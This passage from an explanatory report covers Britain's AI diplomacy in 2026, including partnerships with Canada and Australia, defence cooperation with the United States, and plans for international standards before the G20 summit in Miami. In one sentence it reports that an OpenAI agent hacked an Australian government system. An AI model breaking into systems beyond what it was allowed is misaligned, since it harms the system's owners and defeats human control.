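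The American government is a much less likely source. Its officials had spent the autumn asking other countries not to build oversight bodies. Burnham's call for international limits to prevent a loss of control was closer to Sunak's position in 2023, and to what Amodei was asking for, than to anything the White House wanted from the G20.

### Agreements with other countries

Britain also made AI agreements with Canada and Australia, whose governments did not control access to the leading models. The Canadian partnership dates from May 2024, when the two governments said their institutes would share expertise and exchange staff. Canada's institute later joined the British fund for alignment research. Australia had reason to want help after an OpenAI agent hacked one of its government's systems in 2026.

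Such agreements can give Britain more scientists, more computing power and allies in a negotiation, but they cannot replace access to American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. A joint British, Canadian and Australian team would have been no better placed to test Mythos 5.1 in September than the British were alone.

Burnham's offer to open the UK institute's expertise to other countries follows from this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. If many governments used British methods, a developer could satisfy all of them with one set of tests, and would have a better reason to keep giving British testers access to its models.

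Britain and the United States were still cooperating on AI. In September, the month of the White House's request, the two governments agreed on a partnership on AI for defence. The Trump administration was apparently content to work with Britain on military uses of AI while keeping British civilian scientists waiting for new models. This is awkward for Britain because the partnership makes it more reliant on American technology that its own experts may not have examined first.

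### Before the Miami summit

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, when Britain will take over the presidency. Burnham has said the UK institute will publish proposals for international standards before then. Enikos says Britain's first task will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI, and that disputes within the British government and a tight timetable will make this harder.

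The G20 summit in Miami is not a promising place to start. In July Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who said that the Americans had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). If the two men discuss AI, they may settle more than the other leaders do together.

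In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the research institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on guardrails against a loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. China's reported support for the September guidelines shows that the two countries can agree on a G20 text, though the guidelines committed them to very little.

According to Enikos, Burnham's example is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009 and brought rich countries together to tighten financial regulation. The Americans wanted international action as much as Brown did, because the financial crisis had started in the United States and had already cost their government a fortune. In 2026 they have less reason to accept common rules, because they are ahead in AI and can decide which allies see the newest models. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot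 wait for his own summit in November 2027.
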